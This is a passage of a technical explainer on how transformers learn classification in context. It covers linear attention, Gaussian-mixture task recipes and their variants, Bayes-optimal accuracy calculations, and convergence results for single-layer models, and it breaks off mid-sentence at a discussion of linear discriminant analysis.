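# Gaussian-mixture classification tasks as a model of in-context learning, and what they tell us about language models

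## How a model can learn from labelled examples in its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to adapt to a task from examples in its input while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, neural networks that train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The input to such a model is its prompt, and a prompt can contain a small labelled dataset:

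```
Sentence: A warm, funny film with a great cast. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: The plot drags from start to finish. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: Easily the best thing I saw this year. Sentiment:
```

A capable model continues with "Positive". (The layout follows a sentiment classification template in *Structured Prompting* (2022).) The three labelled reviews are the context examples, written $(x_1, y_1)$, $(x_2, y_2)$, $(x_3, y_3)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the label. The fourth review is the query, whose label the model has to predict. The task is the classification problem that all four lines share, here telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. To make its prediction, the model scores every candidate label given the whole prompt and answers with the highest-scoring one (Dong, Li and colleagues, *A Survey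 on In-context Learning*, 2023).

Ordinary supervised learning would measure the model's errors on the three labelled reviews and change its weights to reduce those errors. A language model instead learns its weights earlier, during pretraining on text, and only its internal activations change while it processes the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this way of learning famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as fitted into the model's window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

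This gain may not be learning in any strong sense. The answer to one trivia question can hardly teach a model the answer to another, so the examples probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. The film reviews raise the same doubt, because a model trained on millions of reviews needs no examples to classify "the best thing I saw this year" as praise. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, without using the context labels. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used those labels. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms neutral on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns from training. The two are hard to separate in a language model because nobody can list all the tasks in web-scale text, so researchers have also built small models whose training data they choose. What such a model can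 do with its prompt depends on one operation, attention.

### Attention, with and without the softmax

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and its successors. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

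It uses three vectors per token, each the product of a learned matrix and the token's own vector: a query vector, a key and a value. (The name is unfortunate here. Every token has a query vector, not only the query of the prompt.) To update a token, the layer takes the inner product of that token's query vector with the key of each available token, which gives one score per token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that the results are positive weights adding up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once,

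$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V,$$

where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, and the division stops the scores from growing with it.

Suppose that each review has become a point with two coordinates, and that the labels are $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative. Let the key of each context token be its point $x_i$ and its value the label $y_i$, and let the query's point be $x = (1, 0)$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the step looks like this:

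| Context example | Point $x_i$ | Label $y_i$ | Score $x_i^\top x$ | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | +1 | 2 | 0.721 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.265 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −1 | −2 | 0.013 |

The weighted sum of the labels is about 0.97, so the prediction is "Positive". Nearly all of it comes from the two examples that point roughly the same way as the query. The negative review points the other way, so its label gets very little weight.

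Linear attention "simply replaces softmax with mean", as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) puts it. The layer uses the scores directly as weights and divides the weighted sum of the labels by the number of context examples, $N$. In the example this gives $(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 + (-2) \cdot (-1))/3 = 5/3$. The prediction is still "Positive", but the negative review now contributes as much as the first positive one, because it lies opposite the query and its negative score multiplied by its negative label is positive.

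The sum can also be rearranged:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^\top x) = h^\top x, \qquad \text{where } h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i.$$

So a layer of linear attention can multiply each context input by its label, average the results into the single vector $h$, and take the inner product of $h$ with the query. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, study the version with one learned matrix $W$ in the middle,

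$$\hat{y} = h^\top W x,$$

and take the sign of $\hat{y}$ as the predicted class. To get there they write each context example as one token, a column with $x_i$ above $y_i$, and the query as a column with a zero where the label would be. They then merge the key and query matrices and fix the remaining weights.

Theorists like this formula because everything in it is a polynomial. Without the softmax, they can compute averages over Gaussian inputs exactly and often write down what training converges to. In Frei and Vardi's version, $\hat{y}$ is linear in $W$, so the training loss is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023) adds that linear attention also suits linear problems, because it takes two softmax attention heads (parallel copies of the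 operation) to match one linear head on linear regression.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, point out that linear attention keeps the pairwise products between inputs that are central to softmax attention, but drops the normalisation and the fully connected layers. When they trained full softmax transformers on the same regression tasks, the amount of pretraining data and the variety of tasks needed for success grew with the input dimension as their theory predicted. Ahn and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer on regression with five-dimensional inputs and found known peculiarities of training full transformers, such as heavy-tailed gradient noise and a clear advantage of the Adam optimiser over plain stochastic gradient descent. This is good evidence that the simplified model captures how training proceeds,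 but much weaker evidence that it captures which rule a trained transformer applies to its prompt.

### Training on random problems with known answers

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach behind most of this theory, though it notes that Müller and colleagues had already trained transformers to approximate Bayesian inference on artificial data in 2021. Garg and colleagues started with an untrained GPT-2-type transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and trained it without any text. For each training prompt, they drew a new random function and random inputs, and computed the function's value at each input. The model had to predict each value from its input and the preceding input-value pairs. They then tested the model on new functions and compared its errors with those of the best known algorithm for the problem.

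Their main case was linear regression. In every prompt, the inputs $x$ come from a standard Gaussian in $d = 20$ dimensions. Each prompt has its own task, a weight vector $w$ also drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the labels are $y = w^\top x$. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this problem is a good testbed because statisticians already know the right answers. Without noise, ordinary least squares recovers $w$ from enough examples. With Gaussian noise, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

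The trained transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 context examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Least squares reaches zero error after 20. Memorised weight vectors cannot explain the transformer's accuracy, because picking the best of the 32 million used in training for each test prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, where the best stored one would leave an error of about 0.5, and it did nearly as well as the original. Transformers can also learn harder functions from examples in the prompt. On random decision trees with 100 context examples, a transformer trained on this task had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-learning program.

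*Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained transformer as a learning algorithm that takes the context examples as input and produces a prediction function for new inputs. In the paper's experiments with noisy regression, the transformer matched the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is the best one possible when the distribution of tasks and data is known.

For a single layer of linear attention, the algorithm can be written out. Take the squared error on the context examples, start from $w = 0$, and make one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The result is

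$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i,$$

which is the same label-weighted average as before, up to the factor $\eta$. Experiments in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a trained linear attention layer performed identically to one such step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, then proved what training leads to when the inputs have a general covariance matrix $\Lambda$. The average of $y_i x_i$ is then close to $\Lambda w$ and not to $w$, so a plain gradient step gives the wrong answer however many examples there are. Training corrects for this, because the learned matrix approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$ as the training prompts get longer.

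But the correction is stored in the layer's weights, so the prompt cannot change it. Zhang and colleagues show that the layer still works with new weight vectors and noisy labels but fails when the inputs in the test prompt have a different covariance than in training. The larger model of Garg and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. On inputs with a skewed covariance, it matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving.

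One linear layer is also a much cruder learner than a deep transformer. With a standard Gaussian input distribution, its rule is a rescaled average of $y_i x_i$. Garg and colleagues found that the plain average, one of their baselines, did far worse than their model. For 20 dimensions and 40 context examples in both training and test, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives an error of about 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the 12-layer transformer. Exact results about one layer therefore describe a simple algorithm that transformers can implement, and larger transformers may well do something better.

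Regression also doesn't cover the film reviews, because their labels are categories. A class label carries a single bit, whereas a regression label is a real number that measures $w$ along one direction. Noise flips a class label to the wrong class, success is measured by how few queries are misclassified, and least squares is no longer the obvious standard of comparison. Regression had an agreed distribution of random tasks, with a fixed input distribution and a Gaussian prior over weights. Frei and Vardi knew of no equivalent for linear classification and proposed one in which every task has its own random class means and each input is its class mean plus Gaussian noise. In the same year, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed the training of a single-layer transformer on tasks of this kind in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*.

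Models trained in this way have seen only lists of independent labelled points, each list drawn from one task, with labels that had no meaning beyond their sign. Ordinary text is mostly not laid out like that, and "Positive" already means something to a language model before the first example. Garg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still open how far large language models learn from their context in the way the small transformers do. It is also unclear which conclusions from Gaussian classification tasks hold for models trained on text.

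## How the artificial tasks are generated, and why

Frei and Vardi's recipe builds a classification task in four steps:

1. Draw a vector $\mu$ uniformly from the sphere of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions. The task's two class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$.
2. For each of the $N$ context examples and for the query, toss a fair coin to choose the label $y = +1$ or $y = -1$.
3. For each of these $N+1$ items, draw noise $z$ from $N(0, \Lambda)$, the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$.
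4. Set $x = y\mu + z$.

The model receives the $N$ labelled examples and the query's $x$, and must predict the query's $y$. The next training sequence starts at step 1 with a new $\mu$, while $R$ and $\Lambda$ stay the same across all $B$ pretraining tasks. Within a task, the inputs come from an equal mixture of two Gaussian distributions, which is why this is called the Gaussian-mixture task model.

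Suppose $\mu = (1.2, 0.5)$, so $R = 1.3$, and $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix $I$. The labels $+1, +1, -1$ and the noise vectors $(0.8, -0.5)$, $(-0.2, 0.5)$ and $(-0.8, 1.5)$ give the inputs $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the same three points that represented film reviews in the attention example. Multiplying each input by its label and averaging gives $h = (1.67, 0)$, a rough estimate of $\mu$ from three examples.

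Each test task gets a new $\mu$. Frei and Vardi also let test tasks differ from pretraining tasks in the length of the mean vector (now $\tilde R$), the number of context examples (now $M$), and the probability $p$ that a context label is wrong. The covariance stays the same.

Giraud and Verzelen (2018), in *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means*, had already used this data model, with equal noise in all directions, as a simplified problem when arguing for a limit on how well any method can cluster data. Frei and Vardi's idea was to draw many tasks from it and train a transformer on them.

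### Random means make the context labels necessary

The sphere is symmetric, so $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are equally likely. Without the context, a given $x$ is therefore equally probable under $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a model that ignores the context labels is right half the time, however much it has memorised. Unlike with the film reviews, flipping every label in the context produces another, equally likely task in which the right answer for the query is also flipped.

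A model could still cheat a little by storing the $B$ pretraining means and using the context only to pick the closest one. This works badly in high dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. With $d = 100$ and 1,000 stored means, the best match for a new $\mu$ typically has a cosine of only about 0.33 with it. At $R = 2$, that direction classifies about 75% of queries correctly, compared with 98% for the true one. Accuracy well above this level on new tasks means that the model has learned a general procedure. (Other artificial tasks let the same clusters and labels recur across sequences, so that memory does help.)

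### A shared covariance makes the best rule linear

Suppose first that someone knows $\mu$ and $\Lambda$ and only has to classify $x$. The two labels are equally common, so by Bayes' theorem the better guess is the class under which $x$ has the higher density. The logarithm of the density ratio is

$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Lambda^{-1} (x-\mu) + \tfrac12 (x+\mu)^\top \Lambda^{-1} (x+\mu) = 2\,\mu^\top \Lambda^{-1} x .$$

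The term $x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x$ appears in both densities and cancels in their ratio. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore predicts the sign of $\mu^\top \Lambda^{-1} x$, and the probability of the label $+1$ is $1/(1 + e^{-2\mu^\top \Lambda^{-1} x})$. Its boundary is a hyperplane through the origin.

If the classes had different covariances $\Lambda_+$ and $\Lambda_-$, the term $\tfrac12 x^\top(\Lambda_-^{-1} - \Lambda_+^{-1})x$ would remain and the boundary would curve. The linear attention layer's output, $\hat y = h^\top W x$, is linear in the query, so the layer could not represent such a boundary.

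The two means must also have equal length, measured with $\Lambda^{-1}$. For general means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the log ratio contains the constant $\tfrac12(\mu_-^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_- - \mu_+^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_+)$, which shifts the boundary away from the origin. Opposite means make this constant zero. If the classes are instead centered at 1 and 3 on a line, with unit noise, the best boundary is at 2 and gives 84% accuracy. A rule of the form $h^\top W x$ has its boundary at 0, so it assigns nearly every point to the class at 3 and gets 58% right. Unequal class frequencies would also shift the boundary, by the logarithm of their ratio.

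The factor $\Lambda^{-1}$ matters whenever some directions are noisier than others. Suppose $\mu = (1, 1)$ and the noise variances are 0.25 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Both coordinates separate the class means by the same distance, but the first is much less noisy. The best rule gives the first coordinate 16 times the weight of the second and reaches 98% accuracy, whereas the sign of $\mu^\top x$ weights them equally and reaches 83%. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the classical method of comparing class means after such a rescaling.

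LDA normally estimates both the means and the covariance from the data. In 100 dimensions the covariance has 5,050 separate entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a short prompt. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, LDA fails because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, as Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule*.

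All tasks have the same $\Lambda$ because, Shen and colleagues argue, a single-layer transformer can compute the difference of the class means from the context but can hardly estimate the covariance there. Fixing the covariance across tasks lets the model learn it in pretraining instead. The average $h$, computed from the prompt, estimates $\mu$, and the matrix $W$, learned in pretraining, can hold $\Lambda^{-1}$, so $h^\top W x$ approximates the best rule. This helped in their experiment with three classes, where the trained transformers clearly beat LDA when the context was short. LDA, which estimates the covariance from the context, caught up as the context grew and that estimate improved.

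The tasks suit the architecture because a single linear layer can handle a flat boundary through the origin and a covariance that never changes. Its success on them is therefore no evidence that it could handle curved boundaries or new kinds of noise.

### With equal noise, nothing beats averaging

A model never sees $\mu$, only examples. Giraud and Verzelen worked out the best rule for this situation when $\Lambda = I$. Multiplying an example by its label gives

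$$y_i x_i = \mu + y_i z_i ,$$

and $y_i z_i$ has the same distribution as $z_i$. Every signed example is thus a noisy copy of $\mu$, whichever class it came from. Let $S$ be the sum of the $M$ signed examples. If the query has label $+1$, then $x$ is one more noisy copy of $\mu$. If it has label $-1$, then $-x$ is.

To compare the two hypotheses, Giraud and Verzelen average the likelihood of all the data over every possible $\mu$. Because all candidates have the same length, the likelihood depends on $\mu$ only through its inner product with $S + x$ (under the first hypothesis) or $S - x$ (under the second). The average over the sphere depends only on the length of that vector and increases with it. The best guess is therefore $+1$ when $S + x$ is longer than $S - x$, which is the case exactly when $S^\top x > 0$. In other words, predict

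$$\text{sign}(h^\top x), \qquad h = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i .$$

This is linear attention with $W = I$. No learner of any size can do better on these tasks. Unlike in regression, extra layers can't help here unless the noise is uneven or the task family has some further structure.

When the noise is stronger in some directions than others, classifying by the sign of $h^\top \Lambda^{-1} x$ is exactly optimal if the means are spread evenly over the ellipsoid on which $\mu^\top \Lambda^{-1} \mu$ is constant. Frei and Vardi put the means on a sphere instead, so the best rule for a short context gives the noisy directions even less weight than $\Lambda^{-1}$ does. The difference disappears as the context grows.

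### How accurate the best rule is

For $\Lambda = I$, a short calculation gives the accuracy of averaging. The noise in $h$ shrinks with the number of examples, so $h = \mu + g/\sqrt M$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The query multiplied by its true label is $\mu + z'$, with independent noise $z'$. The prediction is correct when the inner product of the two is positive:

$$h^\top(\mu + z') = R^2 + \mu^\top z' + \frac{g^\top \mu}{\sqrt M} + \frac{g^\top z'}{\sqrt M} .$$

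The first term is fixed. The other three have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have variances $R^2$, $R^2/M$ and $d/M$. The last of them is a sum of $d$ independent products, so for large $d$ it is nearly Gaussian. The probability of a positive result is then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt{R^2(1 + 1/M) + d/M}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. (For a test task, $R$ here means $\tilde R$.) With $d = 100$ and $R = 2$:

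| Context examples $M$ | $R^2(1+1/M)$ | $d/M$ | Argument of $\Phi$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 100 | 0.385 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 10 | 1.054 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.557 | 0.94 |
| unlimited | 4.0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.98 |

The Gaussian approximation introduces very little error. For a given $h$, the accuracy is exactly $\Phi(h^\top\mu/\lVert h\rVert)$, and averaging this numerically over the noise in $h$ gives 0.650, 0.855 and 0.941 for the first three rows.

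A result by Watanabe and colleagues provides an independent check. They derived the error of a classifier that assigns a point to the nearer of two estimated class means, in the limit where the dimension and the number of examples grow together. With unit noise and equally many examples per class, their result gives an accuracy of $\Phi(R^2/\sqrt{R^2 + d/M})$. This omits only the small term $R^2/M$, which vanishes in that limit. For 10 and 40 examples, the formula gives accuracies of 0.86 and 0.94.

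The $R^2$ term in the denominator comes from the overlap between the classes, which would cause errors even if $\mu$ were known. It limits accuracy to $\Phi(R)$ however many examples are given; at $R = 0.5$, the limit is 69%. The $d/M$ term comes from having to estimate $\mu$ in $d$ dimensions. When this term dominates, the argument of $\Phi$ is about $R^2\sqrt{M/d}$, so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows like $d/R^4$. At $R = 2$, reaching 90% accuracy takes about 18 examples in 100 dimensions and about 175 in 1,000. At $R = 4$ and $d = 100$, a single example gives 92%.

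Giraud and Verzelen prove a matching lower bound. In the notation used here, every possible classifier has an error of at least $c\exp(-c'\min(R^2, MR^4/d))$ for some constants $c$ and $c'$. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, conclude that the hard cases have a signal strength between about 1 and about $d^{1/4}$. Below this range a small error is impossible, and above it a handful of examples is enough. For $d = 100$ the range is about 1 to 3.2, which includes the worked example with $R = 2$.

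In their simulations, Frei and Vardi used pretraining tasks with $R = 5\sqrt d$, which is 50 in 100 dimensions, and 40 context examples per task. One example would have been enough, because the argument of $\Phi$ is already 35 at $M = 1$. The pretraining tasks therefore left almost no uncertainty about the right answer, and only test tasks with a much smaller $\tilde R$ show how well the model combines many weak examples.

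Knowing the optimum also lets a researcher identify the sources of a model's errors. Suppose a trained model is 90% accurate with $d = 100$, $\tilde R = 2$ and $M = 40$. Of its 10 percentage points of error, about 2 come from the overlap of the classes and 4 from the limited context. Better weights could remove the remaining 4.

The researcher can then change one quantity at a time. Changing the dimension $d$, the context length $M$ or the test signal $\tilde R$ changes the optimum as the formula predicts. The number of pretraining tasks $B$, their length $N$ and their signal strength $R$ do not affect the optimum for a given test task, so any change in accuracy must come through the model's weights. Researchers usually can't isolate quantities this way in natural text, because a longer prompt or a harder task tends to change several things at once.

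### Variants of the recipe

Later variants mostly change what the tasks have in common, and with it what a model can usefully store in its weights.

Shen and colleagues drop the requirement that the means be opposite and allow any number of classes $c$. They draw the first mean from a standard Gaussian distribution and obtain each further mean by a random transformation that preserves length as measured with $\Lambda^{-1}$. This keeps the constant in the log ratio at zero, so the best rule picks the class with the largest $\mu_k^\top \Lambda^{-1} x$.

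This version is closer to ordinary classification, but it has two drawbacks for measurement. First, $R$ can no longer be set separately. With $\Lambda = I$, the means have length about $\sqrt d$ and lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so in 100 dimensions the classes hardly overlap. Second, the mix of labels in the prompt now matters. With two classes, the layer needs the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, but if seven of ten examples come from class 1, twice the signed average is centred on $1.4\mu_1 - 0.6\mu_0$. With opposite means, both expressions equal $2\mu_1$, so the mix of labels doesn't matter.

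In Magen and Vardi's variant, the means are opposite and the noise is equal in all directions, but every $\mu$ lies in the same $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional space. A learner that knows the subspace can project all inputs onto it before averaging, which removes the noise in the other $d - k$ dimensions. $k$ then replaces $d$ in the accuracy formula, so for $d = 100$, $k = 10$, $R = 2$ and ten examples, the accuracy rises from 0.85 to about 0.96. The number of examples needed falls from order $d/R^4$ to order $k/R^4$.

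This design tests pretraining more sharply than the original recipe with $\Lambda = I$, where a model needs only a multiple of the identity matrix, which a programmer could supply without training. A model that beats plain averaging on the new tasks must have learned the subspace during pretraining, because it can't be inferred from a short prompt.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) lets the covariance vary between tasks. Kumano studies queries that an adversary has slightly altered, but the recipe is also of interest without the adversary. Each task has its own random orthogonal matrix $U$ (a rotation or reflection), and each input is $x = yUa$, where $a$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The class means are then $\pm U\mu$, the noise covariance is $U\Sigma U^\top$, and the best rule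 uses the direction $U\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. When $\Sigma = I$, this is the same as Frei and Vardi's recipe.

With any other $\Sigma$, the noisy directions differ from task to task, and the model has to infer them from the prompt. A single linear layer cannot do this. Averaged over all tasks, every direction is equivalent, so the best fixed $W$ is a multiple of the identity, and the layer does plain averaging. In the two-dimensional example with noise variances of 0.25 and 4, its accuracy would be 83% even with unlimited context, although 98% is possible. Kumano notes that the family of tasks is still narrow, because they all share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ before the rotation.

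| Variant | Class means | Noise covariance | Shared by all tasks | Best rule for a known task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite means (Frei and Vardi) | $\pm\mu$, with $\mu$ uniform on a sphere | $\Lambda$ | $\Lambda$ and $R$ | sign of $\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$ |
| Several classes (Shen and colleagues) | $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_c$ with equal $\mu_k^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_k$ | $\Lambda$ | $\Lambda$ | class with the largest $\mu_k^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$ |
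| Shared subspace (Magen and Vardi) | $\pm\mu$, with $\mu$ in a fixed $k$-dimensional subspace | $I$ | the subspace and $R$ | sign of $\mu^\top x$ |
| Rotated covariance (Kumano) | $\pm U\mu$, with a new $U$ for each task | $U\Sigma U^\top$ | $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ before rotation | sign of $(U\Sigma^{-1}\mu)^\top x$ |

### Two other models with similar names

Some research on in-context learning uses the term "Gaussian mixture" for problems other than classification. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) studies a regression problem in which the inputs come from a single standard Gaussian distribution and the labels are real numbers, $y = w^\top x$. The mixture is in the prior over tasks. In the paper's main example, which has ten dimensions, the first coordinate of $w$ is either 3 or $-3$, with equal probability, and the other nine are standard Gaussian.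 The mixture describes how tasks differ from each other, whereas in Frei and Vardi's recipe it describes the inputs within one task. Panwar and colleagues also compared their transformer with the exact Bayesian prediction under this prior, and the transformer's errors matched that prediction's errors almost perfectly at every prompt length.

*Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (Chen, Wu and Fang, 2025) uses a model closer to the recipe, since its inputs are also cluster means plus standard Gaussian noise. But the transformer receives no labels and no query. It is given up to 128 points from two to five clusters and has to estimate the cluster means and the share of points in each cluster. Because the order of the clusters is arbitrary, Chen and colleagues score the estimates under whichever matching of estimated to true clusters fits best. Classification can't be scored this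 way, because each cluster has to be given the correct label. If the labels were removed from one of Frei and Vardi's tasks, a perfect clustering method would find $\mu$ and $-\mu$ but would still have to guess which is the class $+1$.

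## What has been proved for one layer of linear attention

Shen and colleagues, Frei and Vardi, and Magen and Vardi have each proved what training does to the rule $\hat y = h^\top W x$ and how well the trained rule classifies examples from new tasks. Their theorems assume different numbers of pretraining tasks and different signal strengths, which affect the matrix $W$ that training produces. All three papers first simplify the attention layer in the same way.

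### From a full layer to one matrix

Let $E$ be the matrix whose first $N$ columns are the context examples, with $x_i$ above $y_i$, and whose last column is the query $x$ above a zero. A layer of linear attention with value matrix $W^V$ and merged key-query matrix $W^{KQ}$ turns $E$ into

$$E + W^V E\,\frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N} .$$

The prediction is the bottom-right entry, in the place of the query's missing label. Only the last row of $W^V$ and the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$ affect this entry. Call the last row of $W^V$ $(v^\top, v_0)$. In the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$, call the top $d$ rows $W$ and the bottom row $u^\top$. Because $y_i^2 = 1$,

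$$\frac1N EE^\top = \begin{pmatrix} S & h \\ h^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top + x x^\top\Big),$$

and multiplying everything out gives

$$\hat y = h^\top (v_0 W + v u^\top)\, x \;+\; v_0\, u^\top x \;+\; v^\top S W x .$$

All three papers set $v$ and $u$ to zero and $v_0$ to one, which leaves $\hat y = h^\top W x$. In 100 dimensions, this fixes 201 numbers and leaves the 10,000 entries of $W$ to train.

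On tasks with opposite means, the simplification doesn't raise the lowest loss the layer can reach. The first term already has the form $h^\top(\text{matrix})\,x$, so some choice of $W$ reproduces it. The other two terms don't depend on the context labels. Flipping all the labels in a task flips the right answer but leaves these terms unchanged, so on average they can only increase the loss. For other tasks, some experimental evidence supports the simplification. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on three classes, a layer with all its parameters free also clearly beat LDA and softmax regression.

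The papers train $W$ with the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\hat y})$, which treats $\sigma(\hat y) = 1/(1+e^{-\hat y})$ as the predicted probability of the label $+1$. Fixing $v_0$ makes this training problem convex, which it would not be if $v_0$ were trained too, because of the product $v_0 W$.

### Unlimited tasks: the weights approach the inverse covariance

Shen and colleagues assume unlimited pretraining tasks, so gradient descent runs on the exact average loss and only the length $N$ of the training prompts is finite. The class means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ must have equal length in the norm defined by $\Lambda^{-1}$, but they need not be opposite.

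Under these assumptions, the loss has a single minimiser $W^*$, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it at a linear rate:

$$\lVert W_t - W^*\rVert_F^2 \le e^{-t/\kappa}\,\lVert W_0 - W^*\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\kappa$ is the ratio between an upper and a lower bound on the loss's curvature. "Linear" means the bound shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof shows the curvature is positive but gives no value for its lower bound, so it doesn't establish how many steps training takes in practice.

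The theorem also locates the minimiser:

$$W^* = 2(\Lambda^{-1} + G), \qquad \text{with every entry of } G \text{ of order at most } 1/N .$$

The factor 2 is needed because $h$ averages the examples with the signs of their labels. When the classes are equally common, $h$ converges to half of $\mu_1-\mu_0$, while the true log-odds of the label $+1$ are $(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$, which contains the full difference.

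$W^*$ has no closed formula because the logistic loss is not quadratic. Shen and colleagues therefore compare the loss at finite $N$ with its limit. For infinitely long prompts, $W = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ reproduces the true label probabilities exactly, so it must be the minimiser. For finite prompts, $2h$ deviates from $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ by order $1/\sqrt N$, partly because of noise and partly because a prompt rarely has equally many examples of each class. These deviations have mean zero, so their first-order effect cancels in the average over tasks. Their squares are of order $1/N$ and do not average to zero, so they shift the minimiser.

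A second theorem concerns new tasks. The error here is the expected gap between the predicted and the true probability of a label. Ignoring constants that depend on the means, the covariance and the query, it is at most of order

$$\frac1N + \frac1{\sqrt M} .$$

The training and test prompt lengths enter differently because a test prompt is a single sample. Its deviation of order $1/\sqrt M$ affects the prediction directly, with no average over other prompts to cancel it. As $M$ grows, the second term disappears but the first remains, so a longer test prompt cannot make up for short training prompts.

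The reason is easy to see for opposite means and $\Lambda = I$. By symmetry, the best $W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, $wI$. If the signed score $y\,h^\top x$ is roughly Gaussian, as in the accuracy formula above, the best multiple is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + 1/N + d/(NR^2)} .$$

With $d = 100$ and $R = 2$, the layer then behaves as follows when the test prompt is unlimited:

| Training prompt length $N$ | Best $w$ | Predicted probability where the true one is 0.88 |
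|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| unlimited | 2.00 | 0.88 |

Training on short prompts produces a $W$ that makes cautious predictions. This suits short prompts, whose $h$ is unreliable, but $W$ is fixed after training, so the predictions stay cautious even when the test prompt is long. In this example the caution doesn't affect classification, because multiplying $W$ by a positive number never changes the sign of $\hat y$. The four layers in the table agree on the class of every query. With uneven noise, the best $W$ for short prompts can also give noisy directions too little weight for long prompts, which makes the decision boundary slightly wrong.

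For $c$ classes, Shen and colleagues write each label as a vector with a one in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere, and turn the $c$ outputs into probabilities with a softmax. (The attention itself stays linear.) Gradient descent again converges at a linear rate, now to $W^* = c(\Lambda^{-1} + G)$ with $G$ of order $c/N$, and the error on a new task is at most of order

$$\frac{c^2}{N} + \frac{c^{3/2}}{\sqrt M} .$$

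To keep this bound unchanged when the number of classes doubles, the training prompts must become four times as long and the test prompts eight times as long. Because this is only an upper bound, the actual error may stay the same with shorter prompts than these. In the experiments, errors moved in the same direction as the bound, rising with the number of classes $c$ and falling with the training and test prompt lengths, $N$ and $M$.

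One of these experiments used six classes in 20 dimensions. With one of the two prompt lengths fixed at 2,000, raising the other from 20 to 2,000 brought the error close to zero. The layer had 400 trainable weights and trained on 10,000 tasks, so assuming unlimited tasks was a reasonable approximation.

### How far this is linear discriminant analysis

Shen and colleagues interpret the trained layer as an approximate form of LDA. In full, LDA predicts $+1$ when

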